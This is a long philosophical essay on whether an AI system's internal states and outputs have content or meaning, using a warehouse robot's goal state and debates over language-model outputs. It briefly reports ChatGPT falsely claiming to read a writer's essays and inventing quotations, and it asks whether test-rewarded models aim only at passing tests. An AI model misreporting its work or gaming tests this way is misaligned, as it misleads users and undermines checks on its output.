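But if workers put up shelf 7 only yesterday, no earlier state has taken a robot there, so training can't have preserved G for doing that. The same problem arises for most human intentions. Someone can intend to build a particular chair, though none of their ancestors survived by building it. Roloff discusses this objection from novel contents in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.

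Millikan illustrates her answer with a chameleon whose skin contains a mechanism with the function of matching the animal to whatever it is sitting on. If we put the chameleon on a tartan rug, the mechanism is supposed to produce tartan, and the pattern is supposed to hide the animal on that rug, even if no chameleon has ever sat on tartan before. (Real chameleons change colour mainly to signal and to control their temperature, but that doesn't matter here.) The pattern has what Millikan calls a *derived proper function*, which comes from the mechanism's general function plus the circumstances. In the same way, if training selected a mechanism for turning any shelf number into a state that takes the robot to that shelf, then a state for a new shelf has a function the first time it occurs.

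Millikan points out that a thing with a derived function may be unable to perform it because the mechanism that made it was working under abnormal conditions. A sick chameleon, for example, might turn plain brown on the rug. Suppose, similarly, that the robot's scanner misreads a 7 as a 1, and the controller goes into the state that normally drives it to shelf 1. The mechanism was supposed to produce a state for shelf 7, but the general rule that pairs states with shelves makes this one about shelf 1. It seems better to follow the rule and say that the robot has the wrong aim, just as the slip of the pen put the wrong word on the list. The steering then works perfectly, and the fault is in the scanner.

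David Papineau applies the same idea to desires. He holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, and that this purpose may come from natural selection or from rewards in the person's own life. Critics reply that natural selection can hardly have favoured some desires for producing the effects that would satisfy them, such as John's desire to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, or people's desires to die, to have sunny weather or to change the past. The last two matter less here, since nobody who understands the situation can *intend* to change the weather or the past. For the others, Papineau could say that people recombine concepts that got their content from more basic beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this reply would have to be worked out in detail to be convincing.

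A useful state also has many useful effects. A desire for food leads to eating, the absorption of nutrients and better chances of reproducing, but a hungry person is usually thinking about food, not the later effects. Papineau tries to single out the immediate effect that the desire itself is responsible for, since the later ones depend on digestion and the rest of the body. Likewise, G is responsible for getting the robot to the shelf, while another part of the controller works the arm, and the company's profit comes later. This is a reasonable way to rule out profit as part of G's content, although it doesn't settle every case.

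Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows that a brain state can be selected for something very different from what the creature seems to want. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps its carriers away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But if somebody plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu will willingly walk up to it.

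Millikan accepts this result, and Carolyn Price defends it on the grounds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Although it is a better reason, it doesn't seem to be the creatures' reason. On Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics, which concerns perception, content depends on what a system evolved to *respond* to, which here is red. The robot could be in the same position. If shelf 7 had a yellow sign throughout training, and the robot follows the sign when somebody moves it to shelf 3, we can say that it has failed to reach shelf 7 or that it has succeeded in reaching the yellow sign. Its history of rewards doesn't settle which description is right, because the sign was always at shelf 7 during training.

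### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys his body, and by chance turns the tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, appears to recognise his friends and writes philosophy. If content depends on a history of selection or learning, Swampman has no thoughts, so he isn't trying to get to the house. Many people find this conclusion absurd, though Davidson denied that Swampman had thoughts.

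Defenders of teleosemantics usually reply that they are describing the nature of thoughts, as chemists describe the nature of water. People can recognise water without knowing its nature, and something could look and taste like water without being water. This is a fair defence against an objection based on a case that will never happen. But the theory also implies that nobody could tell whether a robot's states have content just by examining the robot, however closely. They would also have to know how it came to be that way.

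Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept the same verdict about networks. They imagine an untrained language model whose random starting values happen to match those of a trained model exactly. They say its states represent nothing, although even brief training would begin to change that. But if a company copies a trained controller into a thousand new robots, each copy has its settings because those settings worked in training, so its states presumably keep their functions.

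### Success and inferential role

*Success semantics*, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927, identifies a belief's content by what would make the actions it causes succeed. If a man who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would guarantee that he gets what he wants. Similarly, if an entry in the robot's map combines with G to send it down aisle 3, the entry represents shelf 7 as being in aisle 3.

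This account takes the content of G for granted, because the robot succeeds only if it gets to where G is supposed to take it. One option, similar to Bertrand Russell's theory of desire, is to say that G is about whatever puts an end to it. Wittgenstein objected to Russell's theory that if he wanted an apple and somebody took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, the punch would be what he had wanted. The robot raises the same problem, because a flat battery would also put an end to G, but G isn't about a flat battery. Papineau avoids the problem by first explaining desires through their functions.

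Success semantics needs revision even as a theory of belief. Going to the fridge depends on many beliefs, and on conditions about which the man may have no beliefs, such as the strength of gravity. Papineau replies to the first problem by applying the formula to sets of beliefs. Nanay (2013), in *Success semantics*, concludes that the theory as it stands faces decisive objections, and defends it only for the very simple states that come immediately before an action.

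*Conceptual role* theories explain a state's content by how it interacts with other states. If the robot learns that shelf 7 is empty, G stops. If the battery is low, the robot charges before setting off again. These interactions are a good guide to whether G works like an intention, since they resemble the roles Bratman gives to plans. Conceptual role theories may also help with impossible aims. Piantadosi and Hill, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, point out that "perpetual motion machine" means something although it refers to nothing. An inventor can intend to build one. No such machine has ever caused an intention or resulted from one, but his calculations about friction make it clear what he intends to build.

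A state's role can change when its content doesn't, and may not determine what in the world the state is about. If the robot learns that shelf 7 now holds paint, G's role changes a little, but its content surely doesn't. And a robot in a second warehouse with an identical layout could have a state with the same internal role as G that is about a different shelf. Ned Block's version of the theory deals with this second problem by including a state's links to perception and behaviour in its role. But then we have to say which of those links count, and the disjunction problem returns.

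### Interpretation

Davidson and Dennett hold, roughly, that an agent has whatever intentions make the most sense of its behaviour as a whole. Someone who assumes that the robot is trying to reach shelf 7 can predict, without knowing anything about its circuits, that it will go round pallets, wait at a closed door and carry on after charging. A single trip to shelf 8 counts as a failure because the rest of the robot's behaviour makes much more sense if it is trying to reach shelf 7.

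An intention can have content without a separate internal state that carries it. Dennett once told of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. That description was useful for predicting the program's moves, although nothing in the program explicitly represented that goal. Davidson set a higher standard and held that only a creature able to interpret another's speech can have thoughts, which would rule out a robot that only fetches parcels.

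In the best-known counterexample, Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in an enormous table of possible exchanges. Its answers make sense, but it seems absurd to say that it intends anything by them. Interpretationists can answer that the table would be impossibly large, and that any real system this flexible must work some other way. Millière and Buckner note that language models aren't literally such machines, since they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. This makes the example less threatening to interpretationism in practice, but it still suggests that whether a system has intentions depends partly on how its behaviour is produced.

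Another objection is that interpreters have thoughts of their own, so the theory explains content by appealing to more content. The usual reply is that the pattern in the behaviour exists whether or not anyone interprets it.

### Conscious experience

Searle objects that all these theories leave out the mind. He argues that a person can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O, and that facts about her behaviour or brain cells alone can't settle which she wants. He places the difference in how things seem to her, or would seem if the desire became conscious. In a 2002 paper, Terence Horgan and John Tienson also argued that a basic kind of content depends on experience alone. A brain in a vat whose experiences exactly matched the woman's would share this content, even if it had never been near a piece of oak. On either view, if the robot has no conscious experience, G is about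 shelf 7 only figuratively, as when we call a dry lawn thirsty.

An obvious objection is that the woman still intends to build the chair while she is asleep. Searle replies that an unconscious intention must be able to become conscious, and hers could. His reply doesn't help with states that nobody can become conscious of. Some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and can also respond to the illusion of an edge in a drawing. Scientists commonly say that these cells represent edges, sometimes incorrectly. Searle has to treat that as a figure of speech, which is a serious problem for his view but doesn't refute it.

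Goldstein and Levinstein set these theories aside, partly because it is hard to tell whether an AI system has experiences. That is reasonable for their purposes, but someone who accepts Searle's view can't infer the content of a robot's states from evidence about its circuits and training alone.

### Two tests for a network's states

Researchers who study trained networks have turned some of these ideas into tests. Millière and Buckner describe two, and we can apply both to the robot.

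- *Information.* The state must carry information about the feature it supposedly represents. Researchers record the network's activity on many trips and train a *probe*, a simple program that tries to work out from the activity alone which shelf the robot is heading for. They then try the probe on trips that it hasn't seen before.
- *Use.* The network must rely on that information. A probe can pick up a pattern that makes no difference to anything, so researchers change the pattern and leave the rest of the activity alone as far as they can. If they replace the pattern for shelf 7 with the one for shelf 3, the robot should turn towards shelf 3.

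G could pass both tests without being capable of failure. The angle of a car's steering wheel carries information about where the car is going, and turning the wheel changes where it goes, but the wheel isn't mistaken when the car ends up in a ditch. Now suppose the robot receives an order for shelf 7, goes into the state for shelf 8 and drives there. The tests show that this state correlates with trips to shelf 8 and helps to cause them. They don't show that the robot should have been in a different state, or that it would have failed if this one had taken it to shelf 7. Both claims depend on a standard that the tests can't supply, such as a function that came from training.

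Once a theory supplies the standard, the same methods can help explain errors. If a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether the model's internal state marked the subject as plural, correct only that marking, and see whether the verb changes. If it does, they have some evidence that the model made the error because it misrepresented the subject.

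Decoding "shelf 7" from a network's activity also doesn't show whether the decoded state is an aim or a forecast. If someone permanently blocks the aisle, a forecast that the robot will reach the shelf should disappear, but an aim might persist and lead the robot to look for another route.

### Networks that learn from text

A person who knew no Chinese couldn't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition would lead only to more Chinese. Stevan Harnad used this idea in 1990 to ask how the symbols in a computer could connect with things in the world. Language models turn words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any of the vectors in a model that learns only from text are about things like dogs or uranium, independently of how readers interpret its output. They call this the *vector grounding problem*.

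Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several senses of "grounding", including links to the senses, links between words, and the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. They argue that the grounding problem concerns only *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. On their account, a state is grounded in this way only if it carries information about that thing and selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

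They think the information is easy to find. People who live in the world wrote the text, and the world affected what they wrote. The model's link to uranium is therefore indirect, but so is most people's. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, and we can still think about it.

It is harder to show that a language model's states have the right functions. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that training a network to predict the next token gives its states only linguistic functions. Suppose a model correctly answers that Richard I was king of England before John. It might represent the fact that John succeeded Richard, or only the fact that sentences saying so are common. Butlin preferred the second explanation, partly because he expected such a model to repeat common misconceptions too. On his view, later using the model to answer medical questions wouldn't change what its states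 represent, because that use played no part in shaping the network. He was more optimistic about a chatbot built to diagnose illnesses, because it would need to keep track of the patient's actual symptoms, such as a rash.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens may be a means to something else. Developers train chatbots further on people's preferences, which are supposed to include a preference for factual accuracy. States that help the model give true answers survive this training because of the information they carry. Carrying that information then becomes their function, so they misrepresent when the answer is false. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation. They find this most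 plausible for narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games.

Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training gave the models aboutness, when pretraining is what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content. This seems right. A more serious worry is that people reward answers they *believe* to be true, so training may select states for tracking what raters will accept, much as the kimu's hill-climbing tracks red and not snorf. But children also learn history from teachers who are sometimes wrong, and what they learn is still about kings. How much this worry matters depends on how carefully someone checked the answers.

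According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teleological theory of original intentionality would be circular if the functions it relies on depended on other states with content. This is a worry for chatbots because the people who rate their answers have such states. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are asking whether a model's states have content independently of interpreters, not whether the model could have come to have such states without people. Dog breeding supports them. Shepherds bred sheepdogs with sheep in mind, but a dog's perception of a sheep doesn't get its content from the shepherds. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

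Even if they are right, a state can be about uranium without aiming at anything. For directive content, we should look at training that rewards results. When developers reward a model for code that passes tests, some of its states may survive because they help produce such code. If training also selects a general mechanism for turning requests into such states, then a new request could produce a state with a derived function, as the new shelf did. It may still be unclear whether the state aims at working code or only at code that passes the tests, just as it was unclear whether the robot was aiming for the shelf or its yellow sign.

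Robots are a clearer example. In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a language model to a robot body just to translate commands into movements doesn't give the model's states any new content. They contrast this with newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movements together. In these systems, some states survive training because they lead to movements with the right results. They add that a network's contents may not match human concepts at all. If so, "reaching shelf 7" may be only our nearest translation of what G is about.

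The theories therefore ask for quite different things before an artificial system's state can be about reaching shelf 7:

| Theory | What the system needs | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal and informational | A reliable link between the state and arriving at shelf 7, and some way to exclude accidental results | Arriving somewhere that the theory excludes as accidental |
| Teleosemantics | A history in which selection or training favoured the state, or the mechanism that produces it, for getting the robot to the right shelf | The state doesn't do what it has the function of doing |
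| Success semantics | An aim whose content some other theory explains, and further states that guide action towards it | The action doesn't achieve that aim |
| Conceptual role | The right interactions with the system's other states and, on Block's version, with perception and behaviour | The result doesn't fit the content that the role determines |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes most sense if the system is trying to reach shelf 7; for Davidson, also the ability to interpret speech | An exception to a pattern that otherwise makes good sense |
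| Conscious experience | Experience, or states of a kind that could become conscious | The world doesn't come to match what the system consciously intends, or could consciously intend |

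## The argument that a language model's outputs mean nothing

Some philosophers and linguists hold that words mean something only when somebody intends something by them, and that a chatbot's text therefore only looks like language. But a printed notice can say that a shop is closed even though the paper has no thoughts about shops. A language model's sentences might likewise mean something even if none of its internal states do.

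### The poem on the beach

In 1982 the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a walker who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza. *Against Theory, now with bots!*, an essay that defends them, says the walker has only two possible explanations. Either some agent wrote the poem, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or the marks are an accident of water and sand. Knapp and Michaels say that if the marks are an accident, they aren't words, and there is nothing to interpret.

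Knapp and Michaels applied this to computers. They thought language without intentions was impossible, so for them the only real issue was whether computers can have intentions, which they left open. (Michaels has returned to the beach in many later works, according to *What if?*, a reply to him.)

The critic Toril Moi objects that we recognise the marks as words and can't decide to stop. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover go further in a 2018 book, locating meaning in the person who receives a message. They replace the poem with a peace symbol left by the tide, and argue that American free speech law should protect computer-generated text. The essay replies that mistaking an accident for a sign doesn't make it one. This seems right, because nobody has called a man who mistakes the sound of the wind for his name.

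But the example can't show that the marks are meaningless because no one intended them, since the waves also have no connection with English. They could have left the same marks if English had never existed. A language model, by contrast, produces English sentences because people wrote English. So someone can agree with Knapp and Michaels about the beach and disagree with them about chatbots. To find out whether meaning needs an intention, we need cases with the connection to English but without the intention.

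Knapp and Michaels wouldn't accept that a connection with English could be enough. They argued in a later essay that no criterion, including the rules of a language, can settle a text's identity independently of its author's intention. This is hard to reconcile with the shopping list, on which the man wrote "mint" although he intended "milk".

### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models. They took meaning to be a relation between the form of an expression and what somebody uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text has access only to form, so they concluded that such training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Grindrod 2024, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*).

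Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk, but when the islander says a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

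As a prediction about what systems trained on text could do, this has turned out badly, since chatbots now routinely give sensible answers to such questions. Part of the reason, Grindrod explains, is that statistical analysis can recover features that nobody marked in the data. In one well-known early model, for example, the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". But someone could grant that a model gives excellent advice about bears and still deny that its words mean anything.

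### The argument from intentions

The fullest defence of that denial comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their argument is short:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produces it has the right intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

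If they are right, a chatbot's sentence "Paris is the capital of France" isn't even true. The attitudes can be implicit, so speakers don't have to think about conventions every time they speak. In their usual example, a speaker named Sita has one concept for the flying mammal and another for the thing used in cricket. If her belief about the mammal leads her to say "bat", that is enough for her to have an implicit intention to talk about the mammal.

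Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If it is false, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, although her hearers had no good reason to take it that way.

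The next case is about the pronouns in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. If we add that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, it becomes natural to think that Sita was wearing hers. The second sentence could also mean that Maya was wearing Sita's glasses, or that Sita was wearing Maya's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that only the speaker's intention can settle which of these was said. On their view, if a language model produced the sentences, there would be no fact about which was said.

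Sita also says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is "quite tall". This is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-old boys, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. On this view, her intention again selects the comparison, though there is an exception for a model's output that takes its comparison from the user's prompt.

Finally, Sita says "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English a boot is footwear, and in British English it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. They say Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. They accept the limit Humpty Dumpty ran into, so she can't use the sentence to talk about a car when she is among Canadians in Toronto.

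### From ambiguity to all meaning

These cases show at most that some outputs have no *single* meaning. It might be indeterminate whether a chatbot's "bat" means the animal or the cricket bat, but the word still wouldn't mean a teapot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recognize this and give a more general argument that the outputs mean nothing. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages would give the same marks different meanings. The conventions of English are arbitrary. So, they argue, a speaker's attitudes must tie the words to one set of conventions rather than another.

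This step is the weakest part of their case. The marks could have belonged to many languages, so something has to make them English, but it needn't be an intention of whoever produces them each time. Grindrod, following the philosopher Emma Borg, points out that speakers' intentions may have been necessary to set up a convention without being necessary every time somebody follows it. Sita's concept of the flying mammal is a brain state, and it too could have stood for something else. If its history or role makes it about bats, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain why a word's history can't make the word about bats.

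Their exception for "tall" raises another problem. In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. But if a user's question can settle what "tall" means, it's hard to see why it can't settle what "bat" means.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider "and", which seems like a word a model could use meaningfully because it doesn't name anything in the world. On a conceptual role theory, a model means *and* by "and" if it treats "A and B" as following from A together with B, and treats each of them as following from "A and B". They reply that an electronic circuit called an AND gate has the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of truth and falsehood. The structure concerns truth only if A and B are things that can be true, and they have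 argued that a model's sentences aren't. This reply is fair if one already accepts their conclusion about the other words in the sentence, but it gives no one else a reason to accept that conclusion.

Their case that models lack the right attitudes is mostly about engineering. Text reaches a model as numbered tokens, which needn't coincide with words, and the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans. Because software picks tokens partly at random, the same question can get inconsistent answers. They also argue that training teaches the model to predict tokens, so any intentions it had would be about tokens. This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy. Finally, they say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the vector the model starts with. As Grindrod explains, the network then replaces that vector with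 others that depend on the surrounding words. These objections don't show that models have communicative intentions, and many people who think that chatbots' sentences are meaningful agree that models lack them.

### Useful text without meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can use chatbots to plan journeys and learn history even if the text means nothing, because readers supply a meaning themselves. Adapting an example from Hilary Putnam, they imagine an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell the sentence about the bat in the window. Sita would automatically read the sentence and think of whichever kind of bat came to mind. In effect she would be pretending that a competent speaker of English had written it, though if pressed she would agree that the trail means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she supplies *ersatz meaning*.

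They think that readers of chatbots do the same, and do best to choose the reading that is likeliest to teach them something. The user who asked about flying mammals should take "bat" to be the animal, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. Taking it to be sports equipment would be a bad bet but, strictly speaking, not a misunderstanding. (They follow their own advice. Their paper gives the average height of five-year-old boys on ChatGPT's authority.)

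The argument is less absurd than it sounds, because we can learn from things that nobody means anything by, such as the rings that show a tree's age. But it treats a chatbot's output too much like an ant's trail. Plenty of people could find their way across New York by reading a chatbot's output as English, while nobody could do it by reading ant trails that way. Reading the output as English works because people used English to describe New York, and training shaped the model to use words as they did. So English helps to explain why the chatbot produced those words, and isn't just something that the reader brings to them, as it is with the ant's trail.

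A meaning found in this way may be the work's real meaning rather than a substitute for it. On one version of hypothetical intentionalism, a work's meaning is what readers find when they work out its author's intentions, even if that author is imaginary. *Texts Without Authors* compares six theories of literary meaning and finds that only two show any promise for works written by AI: this version and conventionalism, on which the rules of the language fix what a work means.

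### Three claims that can't all be true

Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as three claims, at least one of which must be false:

- What chatbots produce is meaningful.
- It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a language model's output is not meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent, hold that chatbots have the intentions that meaning is supposed to require. Stone and Stojnić hold that meaning does not require those intentions, in people or in chatbots.

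They describe a doctor who wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. He believes Mary is in Room 9 and his watch says four, so he points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. If words meant something only when they closely matched the speaker's intentions, the doctor would have said nothing meaningful, which neither he nor the nurse would accept.

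In their other case, the doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to the nurse, who tests a patient. Stone and Stojnić say the nurse is wrong about what the doctor meant but right about what the sentence expressed.

Both cases are meant to show that words can mean something other than what the speaker has in mind. They don't show that words can mean something with no intention behind them, since the doctor had many intentions. One was to talk about whoever was in the room he was pointing at, and Bach's treatment of Kaplan's pictures would let that intention fix whom he referred to. The text message is less convincing, because it seems more natural to say that the nurse misread a message about a school test.

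Slips of the tongue make a stronger case. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant loses the point for saying something false about rats, despite never intending to use the word "rats". Stone and Stojnić explain this with psychologists' models of speech. A concept activates an entry in the speaker's mental store of words, the activation spreads to related entries, and the most active entry is selected. Sometimes this is the wrong entry, as when a person asks for a tennis bat. On their account, the selected entry determines which word the person has produced, and the conventions for that word determine what it means. This also explains why Sita spoke falsely about the bat in the window. She believed she was looking at an animal, which led her to select the word for the animal. So her case doesn't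 favour intentions over word selection.

Stone and Stojnić argue that language models select words in a comparable way. Early in training, a model's vectors for "racket" differ only randomly from one occurrence to another. Training pushes some of them towards words like "tennis" and "serve", and others towards words like "din" and "banging", because this improves the model's predictions. By the end, the model treats the two words spelled "racket" differently. Each word also has a causal history that runs through the training text to the people who coined it. In their view, this selection and history are enough for the word to have its ordinary meaning. They compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves in chess although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

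Pronouns are harder, because you can't look up whom "she" refers to in a dictionary. Stone and Stojnić think rules of discourse settle this too. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz poked him *because* of the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. They say these are rules of English and not just clues to what the speaker has in mind, since people can't set them aside even when they want to. Their evidence is a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Thatcher is the only woman in it, but people hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her".

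This is good evidence that a speaker's intention doesn't always prevail. But the rules pick out a person only once we know how the two halves of the sentence are connected, and the same words often allow several connections, so something else has to determine which one applies. In a conversation with a chatbot, the earlier messages or the model's own processing may determine this. If a model produced the sentences about Sita, Maya and the red glasses without any context, perhaps nothing would, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would be right about that output.

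They could also reply that the quiz contestant still intended to speak English and to say *something*. Slips show that people can use a word meaningfully without intending to use that word, but not that they can do so with no relevant intentions at all. Leighton's example in *Do LLMs Speak?* comes closer to showing this. Somebody absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" with no wish to communicate, and a passer-by reasonably takes it as information about the weather. The scribbler may not have meant anything by it, but the note surely says that it is raining, and it's wrong if the day is dry. The note seems to count as an English sentence because the scribbler picked up those words from other speakers of English.

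### Words that keep their functions

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion through Millikan's theory. Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model's internal states any content, but thinks we should examine the model's words instead, using a theory of what makes words meaningful, because we want to know whether the words mean anything.

According to Millikan, words have functions for much the same reason as hearts do. People kept using a word, and others kept responding to it, because this was useful to both. The function of a statement is to give hearers true beliefs, and a particular statement has this function even if nobody believes it. The function comes from the word's history, so it doesn't depend on the mind of whoever produces the word.

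On this view, the ant's trail means nothing because the function of "bat" plays no part in explaining why those marks appeared. Grindrod argues that it does play a part when a language model writes "bat". What people used the word for affected where it appears in their texts, and the model learned from those patterns. Grindrod contrasts this with a much simpler program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, and says this program's analysis is too shallow to capture why people use the words they do. The contrast is hard to draw sharply, because even the simple program writes "dog" only because English speakers did. Its words therefore seem to be English words, although most of its sentences will be nonsense.

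Grindrod admits that more work is needed to explain ambiguous words and words like "that". Theories that explain them without appealing to intentions tend to rely on pointing, tone of voice or what people can see around them, and a language model has little access to any of these. Grindrod suggests that communicative intentions may be one source of meaning, though not one that language models have.

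### False and fabricated outputs

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was reading them, it answered that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines that she hadn't written. It had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can't say what went wrong unless the output had a meaning. The answer was false because it meant that ChatGPT was reading the essays, and the quotations were fabricated because they were presented as lines from her work.

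Hattiangadi and Schoubye can make the same complaints in different words. They describe a model's "hallucinations" as sentences that are false *on their most natural interpretation*. Bender and other colleagues were similarly careful in their 2021 paper calling language models "stochastic parrots", where they wrote of the models' "ersatz fluency and coherence". Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome, but that doesn't show it is wrong.

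A better objection is to ask what makes one interpretation the most natural. If the rules of English and the earlier conversation do, they already provide a standard for calling the output true or false, and it's unclear what we add by saying the output is meaningless. If the most natural interpretation depends only on what occurs to the reader, too little counts as a mistake. Suppose a chatbot writes "Take no more than two tablets" and a patient takes this as advice to swallow at least two. The patient has misunderstood the sentence, not merely made a bad bet. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the patient has only misapplied the rules of English to some marks, but that is what misreading a sentence usually is.

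### What the sentence means and what the system means

Stone and Stojnić agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, so the two sides disagree only about whether literal meaning requires them. Leighton also thinks the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that it does, and warns against moving from the claim that a model has no communicative intentions to the claim that it has no intentions at all, and from there to the claim that its words aren't about anything.

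The premise is close to a truism about speaker meaning, because it's hard to see how anybody could mean something by their words without intending anything, but it has much less support as a claim about sentence meaning. The examples show that something has to determine which reading of an ambiguous sentence applies, and that in people it is often an intention, but not that an English sentence has no meaning until somebody's intention gives it one.

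So when Anthropic's chatbot Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", we can say the sentence is true. Stone and Stojnić stress that this leaves open whether Claude *itself* means that Madrid is the capital. Similarly, ChatGPT's sentence about reading every word of Guinzburg's essays was false whatever was going on inside the system. But it was a lie only if the system was trying to deceive her, and we can't learn that from the meaning of the words.

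## Whether outputs can borrow content from training text, designers or users

A chatbot's sentence may not need an intention behind it to mean something, but its words still have to get their content from somewhere. Names are a good test case. When a chatbot outputs "Aristotle taught Alexander the Great", the first word might be connected to a man who died over 2,300 years ago through the text the model learned from, the people who designed the model, or the user who asked the question.

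### Kripke's chain

Philosophers used to explain what a name refers to by the descriptions people associate with it. On Searle's 1958 theory, "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits enough of what people say about Aristotle, such as that he taught Alexander and came from Stagira. Kripke argued that people can refer to somebody without knowing any such description. If a man's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb, the belief is false, but it is still about Einstein. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, gives the example of someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and concludes that Botticelli is a kind of pasta. If he reports that people were talking about Botticelli, the name in his report still refers to the painter.

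Kripke offered the picture of a chain in place of descriptions. Somebody names a baby, other people pick up the name from the parents, and others pick it up from them. The name refers to the person at the start of the chain, whatever later users believe and even if they don't remember where they heard it.

Kripke added the condition that people who pick up a name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and names her pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't meet this condition. She got the name from other people, but she uses it to refer to her aardvark rather than the emperor.

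A language model's training text is full of earlier uses of "Aristotle", but Kripke's aardvark example shows that, on his account, contact with earlier uses isn't enough to borrow their reference. On this basis, the philosopher Gary Ostertag objects, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that it is unclear whether a model can form the intention Kripke requires. Anyone who thinks that a chatbot's "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle has to show that the model has this intention, that something else can take its place, or that Kripke was wrong to require it.

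### Joining a linguistic community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke. All he knows about Giuseppe Peano comes from one sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, although what he believes fits only Gödel. If an ant's trail formed the same words, they would not be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen say the difference is that Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

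This is a reply to arguments like Bender and Koller's, on which a model has access only to form. The words in the training text have histories too, and Luke's case suggests that a word's history can fix its reference even for somebody who is wrong about the referent. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with other people is through a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that Izzy had joined our speech community, and that his "Peano" referred to Peano.

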